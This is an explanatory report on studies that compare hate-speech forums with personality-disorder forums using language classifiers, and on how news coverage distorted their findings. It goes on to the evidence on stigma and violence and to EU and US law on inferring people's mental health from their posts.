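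A 1988 experiment comes closer to proving that the label itself has an effect. Glyn Lewis and Louis Appleby asked psychiatrists to read a patient's case history, which in some versions mentioned an earlier diagnosis of personality disorder. Psychiatrists who read those versions considered the patient more difficult and less deserving of care. The case was fictional and attitudes may have changed since, but the experiment is relevant because a classifier's output is also a bare label.

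According to the National Elf Service, about 2% of people in the UK could meet the criteria for borderline personality disorder. About three in four people diagnosed with it are women, and in some studies 80% of patients had been abused. Most of the hate-speech texts in Alexander and Wang's study came from men's forums. A finding about forums known for misogyny could therefore add to the stigma faced by a group that is mostly women, many of them survivors of abuse.

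### From a Reddit forum to a person with a disorder

In the abstract of the 2023 preprint of their hate-speech study, Alexander and Wang wrote that they wanted to understand "the role of" hate speech in various communities. In the published version, they wrote that they wanted to identify "potential similarities" in speech patterns, which better describes what they did.

The wording changed again as the finding spread. The table compares the paper, the journal's news release on Scimex and three articles. The articles are Dolan's for the psychology news site PsyPost, Neuroscience News' *Online Hate Speech Resembles Mental Health Disorder Language*, which reprints the release under a new headline, and *Hate messages on social media resemble personality disorders* (2025) from the Catalan newspaper Ara.

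| Where | Wording | What hate speech resembles or is linked to |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, conclusion | "share speech patterns with Reddit communities" | Forums |
| Paper, discussion, as a possibility | "Schizoid Personality Disorder has a predilection for hate speech" | A disorder |
| News release, headline | "language links between Reddit groups" | Forums |
| News release, Alexander's comment | "similar speech patterns to those with cluster B personality disorders" | People |
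| Dolan, headline | "language in Cluster B personality disorder forums" | Forums |
| Neuroscience News, headline | "Resembles Mental Health Disorder Language" | Mental disorders in general |
| Ara, headline | "resemble personality disorders" | Disorders |
| Ara, text | "texts written by people with personality disorders" | People |

Alexander's comment in the release shifted from describing forums to describing people before journalists did. It came a few paragraphs after a statement that nobody could know whether the posters had a diagnosis. In the paper, Alexander and Wang also described their training data as coming from individuals who claimed to have a disorder, although relatives and clinicians post in such forums too.

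The Scimex release also leaves schizoid personality disorder out of its summary of the findings, although it was the label for 24% of the hate-speech texts and the result that had surprised the researchers. The summary does list complex post-traumatic stress disorder, the label for 2%. Without schizoid personality disorder, the remaining disorders seem to neatly confirm the earlier research on the Dark Triad.

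Dolan kept the word "forums" in the headline and included the schizoid result. In an interview for the article, Alexander repeated that hateful communities may make people less empathetic, but also said that people with these disorders may be more likely to engage in hate speech. Dolan reported the researchers' warning against concluding that people with psychiatric disorders are more likely to spread hate, but did not mention the simpler possibility that the forums discuss similar subjects.

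The Ara article goes beyond the study. It says hateful and disorder forums share features including intense emotional expression and a tendency to see others as a threat, neither of which Alexander and Wang measured. It also attributes to them the view that hate speech is marked by "emotional dysregulation", which isn't in their paper. But it gives one of the clearest warnings in the coverage that such studies analyse texts rather than people and can't be used to make diagnoses.

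### Can AI spot a psychopath from Facebook posts?

Other headlines contain claims about individuals. In a study published online in December 2025, Leberecht, Nedderhoff and colleagues compared seven programs for estimating people's Dark Triad scores from their Facebook posts. The news site StudyFinds covered the study under the headline *AI Can Tell If You're a Psychopath or Narcissist* (2026).

The data came from 266 people recruited through a website for small paid tasks. They filled in a questionnaire for each trait and supplied their 15 latest status updates. Each program used 144 measures of a person, mostly counts of different kinds of words, plus age and gender. Random Forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, had the smallest errors for all three traits and did clearly better than the other programs in 15 of 18 comparisons.

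The team acknowledged that its error measure is meaningful only for comparing the programs, so it doesn't show whether even the best one was good. That program relied more on age and gender than on the words in posts when predicting Machiavellianism, and about equally on both when predicting narcissism.

An earlier analysis, *The dark side of Facebook* (Garcia and Sikström, 2013), gives a better idea of the accuracy. It used the 15 latest status updates of 304 Americans recruited in the same way. Leberecht and colleagues probably reused this dataset, since theirs came from other researchers and also started with 304 people. Garcia and Sikström used an older method than today's embeddings to turn each person's updates into a list of numbers, then predicted the person's questionnaire scores from it.

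| Trait | Correlation between predicted and actual scores | Share of variation explained | Chance of ranking two random people correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 0.29 | 8% | 59% |
| Narcissism | 0.16 | 3% | 55% |
| Machiavellianism | 0.05 | 0.3% | 52% |

The second column of figures is the square of the correlation, r. The last column is the chance of ranking two people correctly, calculated as ½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π, which assumes that both sets of scores follow a bell curve. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The psychopathy questionnaire was also weak. Its reliability, which measures how consistently people answer related questions, was 0.50, and researchers usually want at least 0.70.

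None of the participants had a diagnosis of psychopathy, because no such diagnosis exists. Cockerill (2026) explains in *Bold, Mean, Disinhibited* that the term isn't in the American diagnostic manual and that everyone has psychopathic traits to some degree. A questionnaire score places a person on a scale, but the word "psychopath" implies a distinct type of person.

The 2013 coverage was very similar. Refinery29 (2013) told readers that their Facebook profile might reveal that they were psychopaths. Klee's *Your Facebook posts can reveal if you're a psychopath* linked the results to antisocial personality disorder, which the researchers hadn't assessed, and added that if someone in your feed seems unhinged, "they very probably are". The university's press release on the news service Cision, *Dark personality traits revealed on Facebook*, listed decapitation, pornography and butchers among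 the subjects that might indicate psychopathy.

The StudyFinds article is fairly careful, unlike its headline. It mentions the small sample and includes a disclaimer that nobody should use the programs to diagnose or label people. It also reports that Leberecht and colleagues see a possible use in screening job applicants, if the applicants consent and a human makes the decision. With correlations like those from 2013, such screening would wrongly flag many harmless applicants.

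### Does personality predict hateful writing?

In *Dark Personality Traits and Online Toxicity*, Cerulli, Tessa and colleagues (2025) directly compared people's personality scores with what they wrote online. They recruited 114 Reddit users who completed questionnaires and let the team collect their comments, almost 57,000 in all. People with higher scores for dark traits reported being uncivil online more often, but none of the traits significantly predicted the toxicity of their comments, as rated by software.

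The software seems to measure something real, because people who said they were often uncivil wrote more toxic comments, as did people who said they were often targets, Hedrih (2026) notes in *The link between dark personality traits and online toxicity is more nuanced*. The researchers also tried published formulas for estimating dark traits from text, but the results didn't match the questionnaires.

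A sample of 114 is too small to rule out a weak link, and would usually fail to detect a correlation of 0.16, the figure for narcissism on Facebook. The participants were also ordinary Reddit users, so the study can't show whether the most extreme posters have unusual personalities. The study is still much better evidence on this question than a comparison of forums, and it doesn't support the idea that hateful writing reveals a person's personality.

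Other research suggests that hostile writing depends partly on the setting. *Dynamics of online hate and misinformation*, a study of more than a million comments on Italian YouTube videos, found occasional toxicity among ordinary users but no group of "pure" haters. Users were toxic more often when commenting among people they disagreed with, and longer discussions were more toxic. *Women who hate men* (Petrova, 2026) reports that Reddit communities devoted to hating men and those devoted to hating women behave and write in very similar ways. One possible explanation is that hostile groups develop a similar style regardless of who joins them.

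Still, distress may well partly explain harmful attitudes among some people in some groups. Researchers at Swansea University and the University of Texas at Austin surveyed 561 self-identified incels in Britain and the United States. Poor mental health and commitment to incel ideology predicted harmful attitudes about twice as strongly as time spent in incel networks. But the survey covered one unusual group at one time, and its result concerns ideology as well as distress.

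### Does mental illness predict violence?

People with some mental disorders are more likely than others to be violent, but they commit a small share of all violence. Jeffrey Swanson and colleagues analysed the Epidemiologic Catchment Area study, which interviewed thousands of American adults in the early 1980s. About 16% of people with a serious mental illness (schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or major depression) had ever been violent, compared with 7% of people with no disorder. The rate was much higher among people who misused alcohol or drugs. The researchers estimated that serious mental illness on its own accounted for about 4% of violence.

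Personality disorders have a stronger link to violence. Rongqin Yu, John Geddes and Seena Fazel (2012) pooled studies from several countries and found that people with a personality disorder had about three times the general population's odds of violence. The odds were far higher for antisocial personality disorder, but that result is partly circular because the diagnostic criteria include repeated fights or assaults.

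Even if people with a disorder are three times as likely to be violent as other people, nearly all of them can still be non-violent. Suppose 200 of 10,000 people have a disorder, and that in a given year 3% of them and 1% of the others are violent. Then 194 of the 200 people with the disorder are not violent that year.

| | Violent | Not violent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the disorder | 6 | 194 | 200 |
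| Don't have it | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Total | 104 | 9,896 | 10,000 |

About 6% of the violent people have the disorder, and 97% of people with the disorder aren't violent. The same reasoning would apply to hate speech if people with a disorder were three times as likely to post it, but no survey seems to measure hate speech by diagnosis.

### Which harms have evidence behind them?

The best-supported harm is that news coverage can strengthen the association between mental illness and danger. In 2013, Emma McGinty and colleagues reported an experiment with about 1,800 American adults. Those who read a news story about a mass shooting by a person with a serious mental illness had more negative attitudes towards people with such illnesses than those who read no story. An article about Reddit language is much milder, and its effect may be smaller. But readers can easily generalize from a hateful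 forum to people with the disorder, and some of the coverage had already made that connection.

Platforms or moderators might also treat a disorder community as suspect. If an embedding model places r/narcissism close to hate-speech forums, a filter trained on those forums could flag posts by people discussing their anger or their relationships. There are no reports of this happening because of the 2025 study, but Ben Hutchinson and colleagues (2020) found that software for rating toxicity gave sentences higher scores merely because they mentioned a disability, including mental illness.

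Hutchinson and colleagues found similar biases in embeddings, and also that texts about mental illness often discussed gun violence, homelessness and drug addiction. A language model trained on such texts may learn to associate mental illness with these topics. Some of the similarity between hate-speech and disorder forums may therefore come from stigma in the model's training data. Alexander and Wang didn't test for this. One test would be to write pairs of posts that differ only in whether they mention a disorder, then check whether the mention moves the embedding closer to the hate-speech forums.

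People might also leave support communities, or never join, if they think outsiders regard the members as hateful or are analysing what they write. This is plausible because many people use these forums to discuss things they would hide elsewhere, but there seems to be no evidence that it has happened. Researchers could check whether the number of people posting in r/NPD and r/BorderlinePDisorder fell after the mid-2025 coverage, compared with similar forums that the articles didn't mention.

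Explaining hatred as an illness may also shift responsibility away from the people who express it. Alexander and Wang suggest approaching hate speech "as though" it were a psychiatric disorder, although they state that it is a social phenomenon and isn't actually a Cluster B disorder. The nearest evidence comes from Erlend Kvaale and colleagues (2013), who combined 28 experiments on how people explain psychological problems. They found that biological explanations made people blame those affected less but also made them more pessimistic about recovery. If hate speech worked the same way, people who write it could be blamed less, while people who do have a personality disorder would share a label with them.

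### Do disclaimers and better wording help?

Alexander and Wang warned readers against linking psychiatric disorders to hate speech, and wrote that careless interpretation could worsen stigma. Versions of this warning appeared in the press release and all three articles, which is unusually good for news coverage. Neuroscience News put it in a question-and-answer box at the top of the page.

Some evidence suggests that caveats work. In four experiments published in 2019, Lewis Bott and colleagues gave people news stories about science with and without caveats. Readers considered the stories with caveats more cautious but were no less interested in them, which weakens a common excuse for leaving caveats out. The experiments didn't measure stigma, though, and the participants read whole stories. Somebody scrolling past the Neuroscience News headline would see only the claim that hate speech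 resembles the language of mental disorder.

Changing the main claim would probably help more than adding a warning after it. For example, "Posts in r/TheRedPill resemble posts in r/narcissism" is short, accurate and hard to mistake for a statement about patients.

The best argument for this research is that similarities in language could point to ways of helping people. Alexander and Wang hope that techniques from therapy will make replies to hate speech more effective. Entwistle (2026) argues in *How the words people use reveal hidden patterns of personality dysfunction* that a person's everyday word use can show signs of personality problems, often sooner than people might expect. Finding these problems early could be valuable, since borderline personality disorder, for example, can respond to treatment.

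A label helps a person only if it leads to better care. In Seal and colleagues' interviews, a personality disorder diagnosis made things worse for people in emergency departments and on wards, while clinicians in specialist services gave a quite different account. Someone whose writing suggests a personality disorder might therefore benefit from a referral to a specialist service but be harmed if the label appeared in their hospital notes. A study of early detection would need to follow people after the referral and ask them whether their care improved.

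## Which laws, platform rules and research standards apply?

Suppose a company copies the public Reddit posts a woman has written under a made-up name. It runs them through a classifier trained on online communities about psychiatric disorders and records "probably bipolar" beside her username. In the European Union, this is probably illegal without her explicit consent. In the United States, whether it is legal depends on which state she lives in and what the company does with the label.

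The rules are much weaker for a finding about a forum than for one about a person. A statement such as "posts in r/TheRedPill resemble posts in r/narcissism" does not identify anyone, so privacy law restricts how researchers handle the underlying posts but not the statement itself.

### Inferred health data under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information about anyone who could reasonably be identified, so a made-up name doesn't necessarily exclude the woman's posts. It also applies to companies outside the EU that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU. Article 9 prohibits using "special categories" of data, including data about physical or mental health, unless one of ten exceptions applies.

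Since 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has rejected arguments similar to one the company might make, that it holds only some posts and a guess because the woman never told it about her health. *Case C-184/20* (2022) concerned a Lithuanian law under which declarations of interest, including details of a spouse or partner, were published online. The court ruled that a partner's name was special-category data because it can indirectly reveal a person's sexual orientation.

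In 2023, in *Case C-252/21*, the court applied the same reasoning to Facebook's records of the other websites and apps that its users visited. The prohibition applies even if the information revealed is wrong or the company wasn't looking for it, so the woman would have the same protection if she didn't have bipolar disorder. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the prohibition covers all of the data, which matters to anyone who downloads an archive of Reddit.

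The ruling closest to the "probably bipolar" label is about a German pharmacy that sold medicines on Amazon. The court held that an order for a non-prescription medicine is health data even if it is only probable that the customer will take it (press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23*, 2024). Resembling a forum is much weaker evidence of illness than buying a medicine, but that is unlikely to help the company, because it has drawn a conclusion about her health and recorded it under her username.

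Two exceptions might still apply, one for explicit consent, which the company hasn't asked for, and one for data that a person has "manifestly made public". If the woman wrote in r/bipolarreddit that she has bipolar disorder, the second exception may cover that statement. It is much less likely to cover a label based on her posts about cooking, because she never published the label. In a 2024 case brought by the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems, the CJEU ruled that his public remark about his sexual orientation didn't allow Facebook's owner to use other data about his orientation for personalised advertising.

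Removing the names of disorders from the posts wouldn't solve the company's problem. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis warned after the 2022 ruling that deleting sensitive fields from a database may not be enough if a program can still infer the same facts from other data.

The GDPR also entitles the woman to know about the label, see it and, in many cases, have it deleted, and regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide revenue. But she can use these rights only if she learns the label exists, and a company without a European office may ignore the regulator. In 2024, the Dutch regulator fined the American company Clearview AI €30.5 million for building a database of faces from online photographs, and Clearview replied that the GDPR didn't apply to it. Universities can rely on an exception for research, but its conditions depend partly on national law.

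### The attempt to exclude inferences

A draft of the European Commission's "Digital Omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital law, leaked in November 2025. It would have removed much of this protection by limiting the special categories to data that "directly reveals" a trait about a specific person. According to PYMNTS, a financial news site, the draft explicitly excluded information inferred by comparison or deduction. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2025), in *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*, concluded that inferred traits would have lost special-category status.

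The Commission dropped the change to the scope of sensitive data before it published its proposed GDPR amendments on 19 November. Anu Talus, who chairs the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the umbrella body for national regulators, was "quite relieved", Newman (2025) reported in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*.

The published proposal still contained two relevant changes. The first would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that the same information could be personal data for one organisation but not for another that couldn't identify the person. Someone holding an archive of Reddit usernames could then have argued that the GDPR didn't apply. The second was an exception for sensitive data that ends up in an AI system incidentally. In a joint opinion, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees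 the EU's own institutions, urged lawmakers to reject the first change. They were more favourable to the second in their press release, *Digital Omnibus* (2026).

That exception would probably help a company whose general-purpose language model was trained on some posts from r/depression. It wouldn't obviously help a company that labels people by disorder, because its system exists to produce health information. Such a company could still benefit indirectly, since a general-purpose model trained on those posts may be able to make the same inferences.

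On 21 October 2026, EU governments agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*). Their position keeps the existing definition of personal data (White, 2026, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*) and would allow the use of sensitive data in AI training with safeguards. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, "More AI training, less data protection"). Negotiations can start only after the European Parliament settles its own position, which it expects to do in February. For now, the current GDPR and the court's rulings apply.

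### What the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. In its *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025), the European Commission interprets the ban as covering only systems that use biometric data, meaning the results of technical processing of someone's "physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics". The ban itself, in Article 5, doesn't mention biometric data, and its wording seems to cover software that scans employees' messages for signs of distress. The Commission argues that the ban should be limited for consistency with Article 3, which defines emotion recognition systems as ones that use biometric data.

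Under the guidelines, the ban doesn't cover a program that infers emotions from written text to determine an article's tone. The guidelines describe behavioural biometrics in terms of movement and motor skills, such as the way someone walks or types, though one could argue that writing style is a behavioural characteristic too. By that description, an employer's program that infers anger from an employee's typing rhythm would break the law, while one that infers it from the typed words wouldn't. The guidelines aren't binding, and the CJEU could interpret the ban differently.

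Even if the ban were not limited to biometric data, it might not cover a label like "probably bipolar", because a disorder isn't an emotion. Under the guidelines, identifying whether a person is sick is not emotion recognition.

The act's ban on social scoring is more likely to help the woman. It applies when an AI system scores people on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or in an unrelated context. One of the Commission's examples is a public agency that profiles families using data such as the parents' mental health, and takes children away after minor lapses. Another is a credit agency that uses unrelated personal characteristics to decide who gets a housing loan. A landlord who rejected the woman because of a score based on her Reddit posts could well be breaking this rule. The ban still allows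 many uses, including scoring for a legitimate and specific purpose, and the guidelines list using relevant health data to diagnose patients as lawful.

Some narrower EU laws are clearer. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, bars lenders from using special-category data or information from social networks to assess whether someone can repay a loan. The Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from showing people advertisements based on profiling that uses special-category data. So a lender couldn't use the label to judge her loan application, and a social network couldn't use it to show her an advertisement for a clinic.

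### Health privacy in the United States

The best-known American health-privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), covers health insurers, most health care providers, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and contractors who handle data for them. It limits who may see the words "bipolar disorder" in the woman's hospital record. It doesn't apply if a marketing company analyses her posts and writes the same words in a database, because the company isn't one of these organisations and doesn't work for one.

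Washington State passed the My Health My Data Act in 2023 to fill this gap. It covers information that identifies a person's past, present or future physical or mental health, including data "derived or extrapolated from nonhealth information" by means such as machine learning. A company generally needs consent to collect such data unless it needs the data for a service the person has requested. It needs a separate signed authorisation to sell the data, and people can sue over violations. Nevada has a similar law, but only the state can enforce it.

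Washington's law seems to cover exactly this kind of label, "probably bipolar". However, its definition of personal information excludes publicly available information, and the company would argue that it used only public posts. The stronger argument is that the law still applies because the company created the label, which wasn't public. The law also doesn't protect people acting as employees or apply to government agencies, so a police force could make the same inference without breaking it.

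In a 2022 opinion on California's general privacy law, Attorney General Rob Bonta concluded that a company's inferences about a consumer are personal information even when the company draws them from public sources. A Californian can therefore ask a large company for the inferences it holds about her. She can also restrict some uses of sensitive information, but the company usually doesn't need her consent to use it.

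In two 2025 cases, regulators treated inferences about people as a source of harm. In July, the health website Healthline agreed to pay California $1.55 million. The state alleged, among other things, that Healthline had shared with advertisers article titles suggesting that a reader had received a particular diagnosis. In January, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, finalised an order against the data broker Gravy Analytics. The FTC had accused it of unfairly selling sensitive inferences, including medical ones, drawn from phone location data. Neither case involved psychiatric labels based on writing, but the FTC's argument could also apply to inferences from text.

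Other federal laws matter if an employer uses the label. The Americans with Disabilities Act protects people whom an employer wrongly regards as having an impairment, so the woman could have a claim even if the label is false. The Fair Credit Reporting Act may apply if the company sells its profiles for hiring decisions. Employers must then notify applicants before rejecting them because of a report, and applicants can dispute errors. In 2012, the data broker Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle FTC charges that it had marketed profiles, built partly from social media, to recruiters without following that law. Applicants will find it hard to use either law if the employer never mentions the label.

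### When a classifier becomes a medical device

In both the EU and the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. American law includes products "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease", and the EU's Medical Device Regulation includes software intended to diagnose, predict or monitor disease. The same classifier could therefore be a medical device if a company sells it to clinics as a test for bipolar disorder, but not if the company sells its output to advertisers.

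A company that makes a diagnostic claim has to produce evidence for it. Under the EU regulation, software that informs diagnostic decisions is in class IIa or higher, so an outside body normally has to assess it before sale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would expect evidence that the classifier works on patients, which scores for sorting posts by subreddit wouldn't provide.

The United States exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions if the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation. A classifier that uses 1,536 unlabeled embedding values would have difficulty meeting that condition. The United States also exempts software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle, such as an app that suggests breathing exercises for stress.

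These laws would stop a company from selling an untested program as a diagnostic tool. They don't stop the company from using the program to make the same guess about someone for another purpose, or from describing a person as having "mood instability" in a marketing file. A university team that trains a classifier and publishes its scores isn't selling a device either, even if its paper makes claims about diagnosis.

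### What Reddit and X allow

As of 2025, X's developer policy prohibited developers from deriving or inferring a user's health, or storing such an inference. It listed political beliefs, religion and sexual orientation among the other sensitive traits. It allowed aggregate analysis if the developer stored no personal data, such as usernames. Under this policy, a developer couldn't record "probably bipolar" for a user but could estimate how often people mentioned low mood in a given month.

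Reddit's *Public Content Policy*, introduced in 2024, bars organisations that license its data from using it to identify individuals or their personal information, including for targeted advertising. It also bans using the data for background checks or government surveillance, and requires licensees to respect users' decisions to delete posts. Selling an advertiser or recruiter a prediction that a user is probably bipolar would conflict with these rules.

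Platform terms are contracts, so they are weakest against people who never accepted them. Someone who downloads an old archive from a third party may never have agreed to Reddit's terms. Reddit cut off Pushshift, the main source of such archives, in 2023 and later restored access only for moderators, but copies of the older data still circulate. In 2024, a federal judge in California ruled that Meta's terms didn't prohibit the data company Bright Data from collecting public Facebook and Instagram pages while logged out. A platform can close an account or sue, but the people described in the data usually can't enforce its terms.

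Restricting access can also harm careful research. Di Cara, Maggio and colleagues (2023) note in *Methodologies for Monitoring Mental Health on Twitter* that Facebook and Instagram had removed researchers' access because they wanted tighter control of user data. Such restrictions may keep researchers who follow the rules from getting new posts, but they don't stop others from breaking the rules by using old copies.

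### Why ethics committees often don't review this work

Many teams that study public posts argue that they aren't doing human subjects research. Even if an ethics committee disagrees because the posts identify their writers, the Common Rule, which governs federally funded research in the United States, exempts secondary research on publicly available data. An American university researcher who labelled the woman's posts might therefore not need a committee's approval, but the same work in Germany would have to comply with the GDPR.

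Shewcraft explains that, under the policy of the journal *JMIR AI*, analysing large amounts of public online text isn't research on human participants and doesn't require a review board's approval. The article adds that the forums could be read without logging in, that the posts were analysed in aggregate and that nobody tried to identify or contact the users. These precautions are sensible, but the policy applies to public text regardless of what researchers infer from it.

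Under the Common Rule, review boards also should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy, as research risks. This keeps boards from blocking studies because they dislike the likely conclusions. But a board reviewing a study like Alexander and Wang's might therefore have no authority to consider whether the findings would add to the stigma of borderline personality disorder.

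### Proposals for better practice

Researchers have proposed stricter standards. In 2017, Adrian Benton, Glen Coppersmith and Mark Dredze recommended that teams working on social media and health protect sensitive data, remove identifying details from anything they publish and avoid linking accounts across websites. Di Cara and colleagues warn that a shared dataset may contain inferred diagnoses of people who never agreed to take part, and that a shared model can be used to infer diagnoses of people who weren't in the study.

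The table compares five practices that researchers have recommended or tried.

| Practice | What it would prevent | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Using clinical diagnoses, with the patients' consent | Treating membership of a forum as an illness | Volunteers may differ from other patients |
| Asking people to donate their own archives | Studying people without their knowledge | Archives can include messages from friends who didn't agree |
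| Reporting only group results | Publishing a label for an individual | The team may still hold individual scores, and a group result can stigmatise |
| Paraphrasing posts instead of quoting them | Finding the writer with a search engine | Unusual details can still identify someone |
| Including patients in the research team | Missing harms that patients would recognise | A few patients can't represent everyone with the diagnosis |

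Some of these practices conflict. Clinical labels would make classifiers more meaningful, but a file that links diagnoses to years of someone's posts is much more dangerous than a file of subreddit names. Di Cara and colleagues want researchers to share high-quality data with known diagnoses, because each team would otherwise have to collect its own. One compromise is to restrict access. For example, researchers must apply and accept the University of Maryland's conditions before they can use its set of Reddit posts rated for suicide risk.

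Few researchers have the clinical data that the first practice requires. Di Cara and colleagues reviewed 164 Twitter studies published between 2013 and 2021, which used 119 original datasets. Only 16 datasets included information about users' mental health from a source other than the posts, and 68 had neither that information nor clinical input into the labels. A journal that insisted on clinical diagnoses would have had to reject most of this research. A more realistic rule would let authors use proxy labels but require them to describe the result as a classification of posts or forums, in the title as well as in the limitations.
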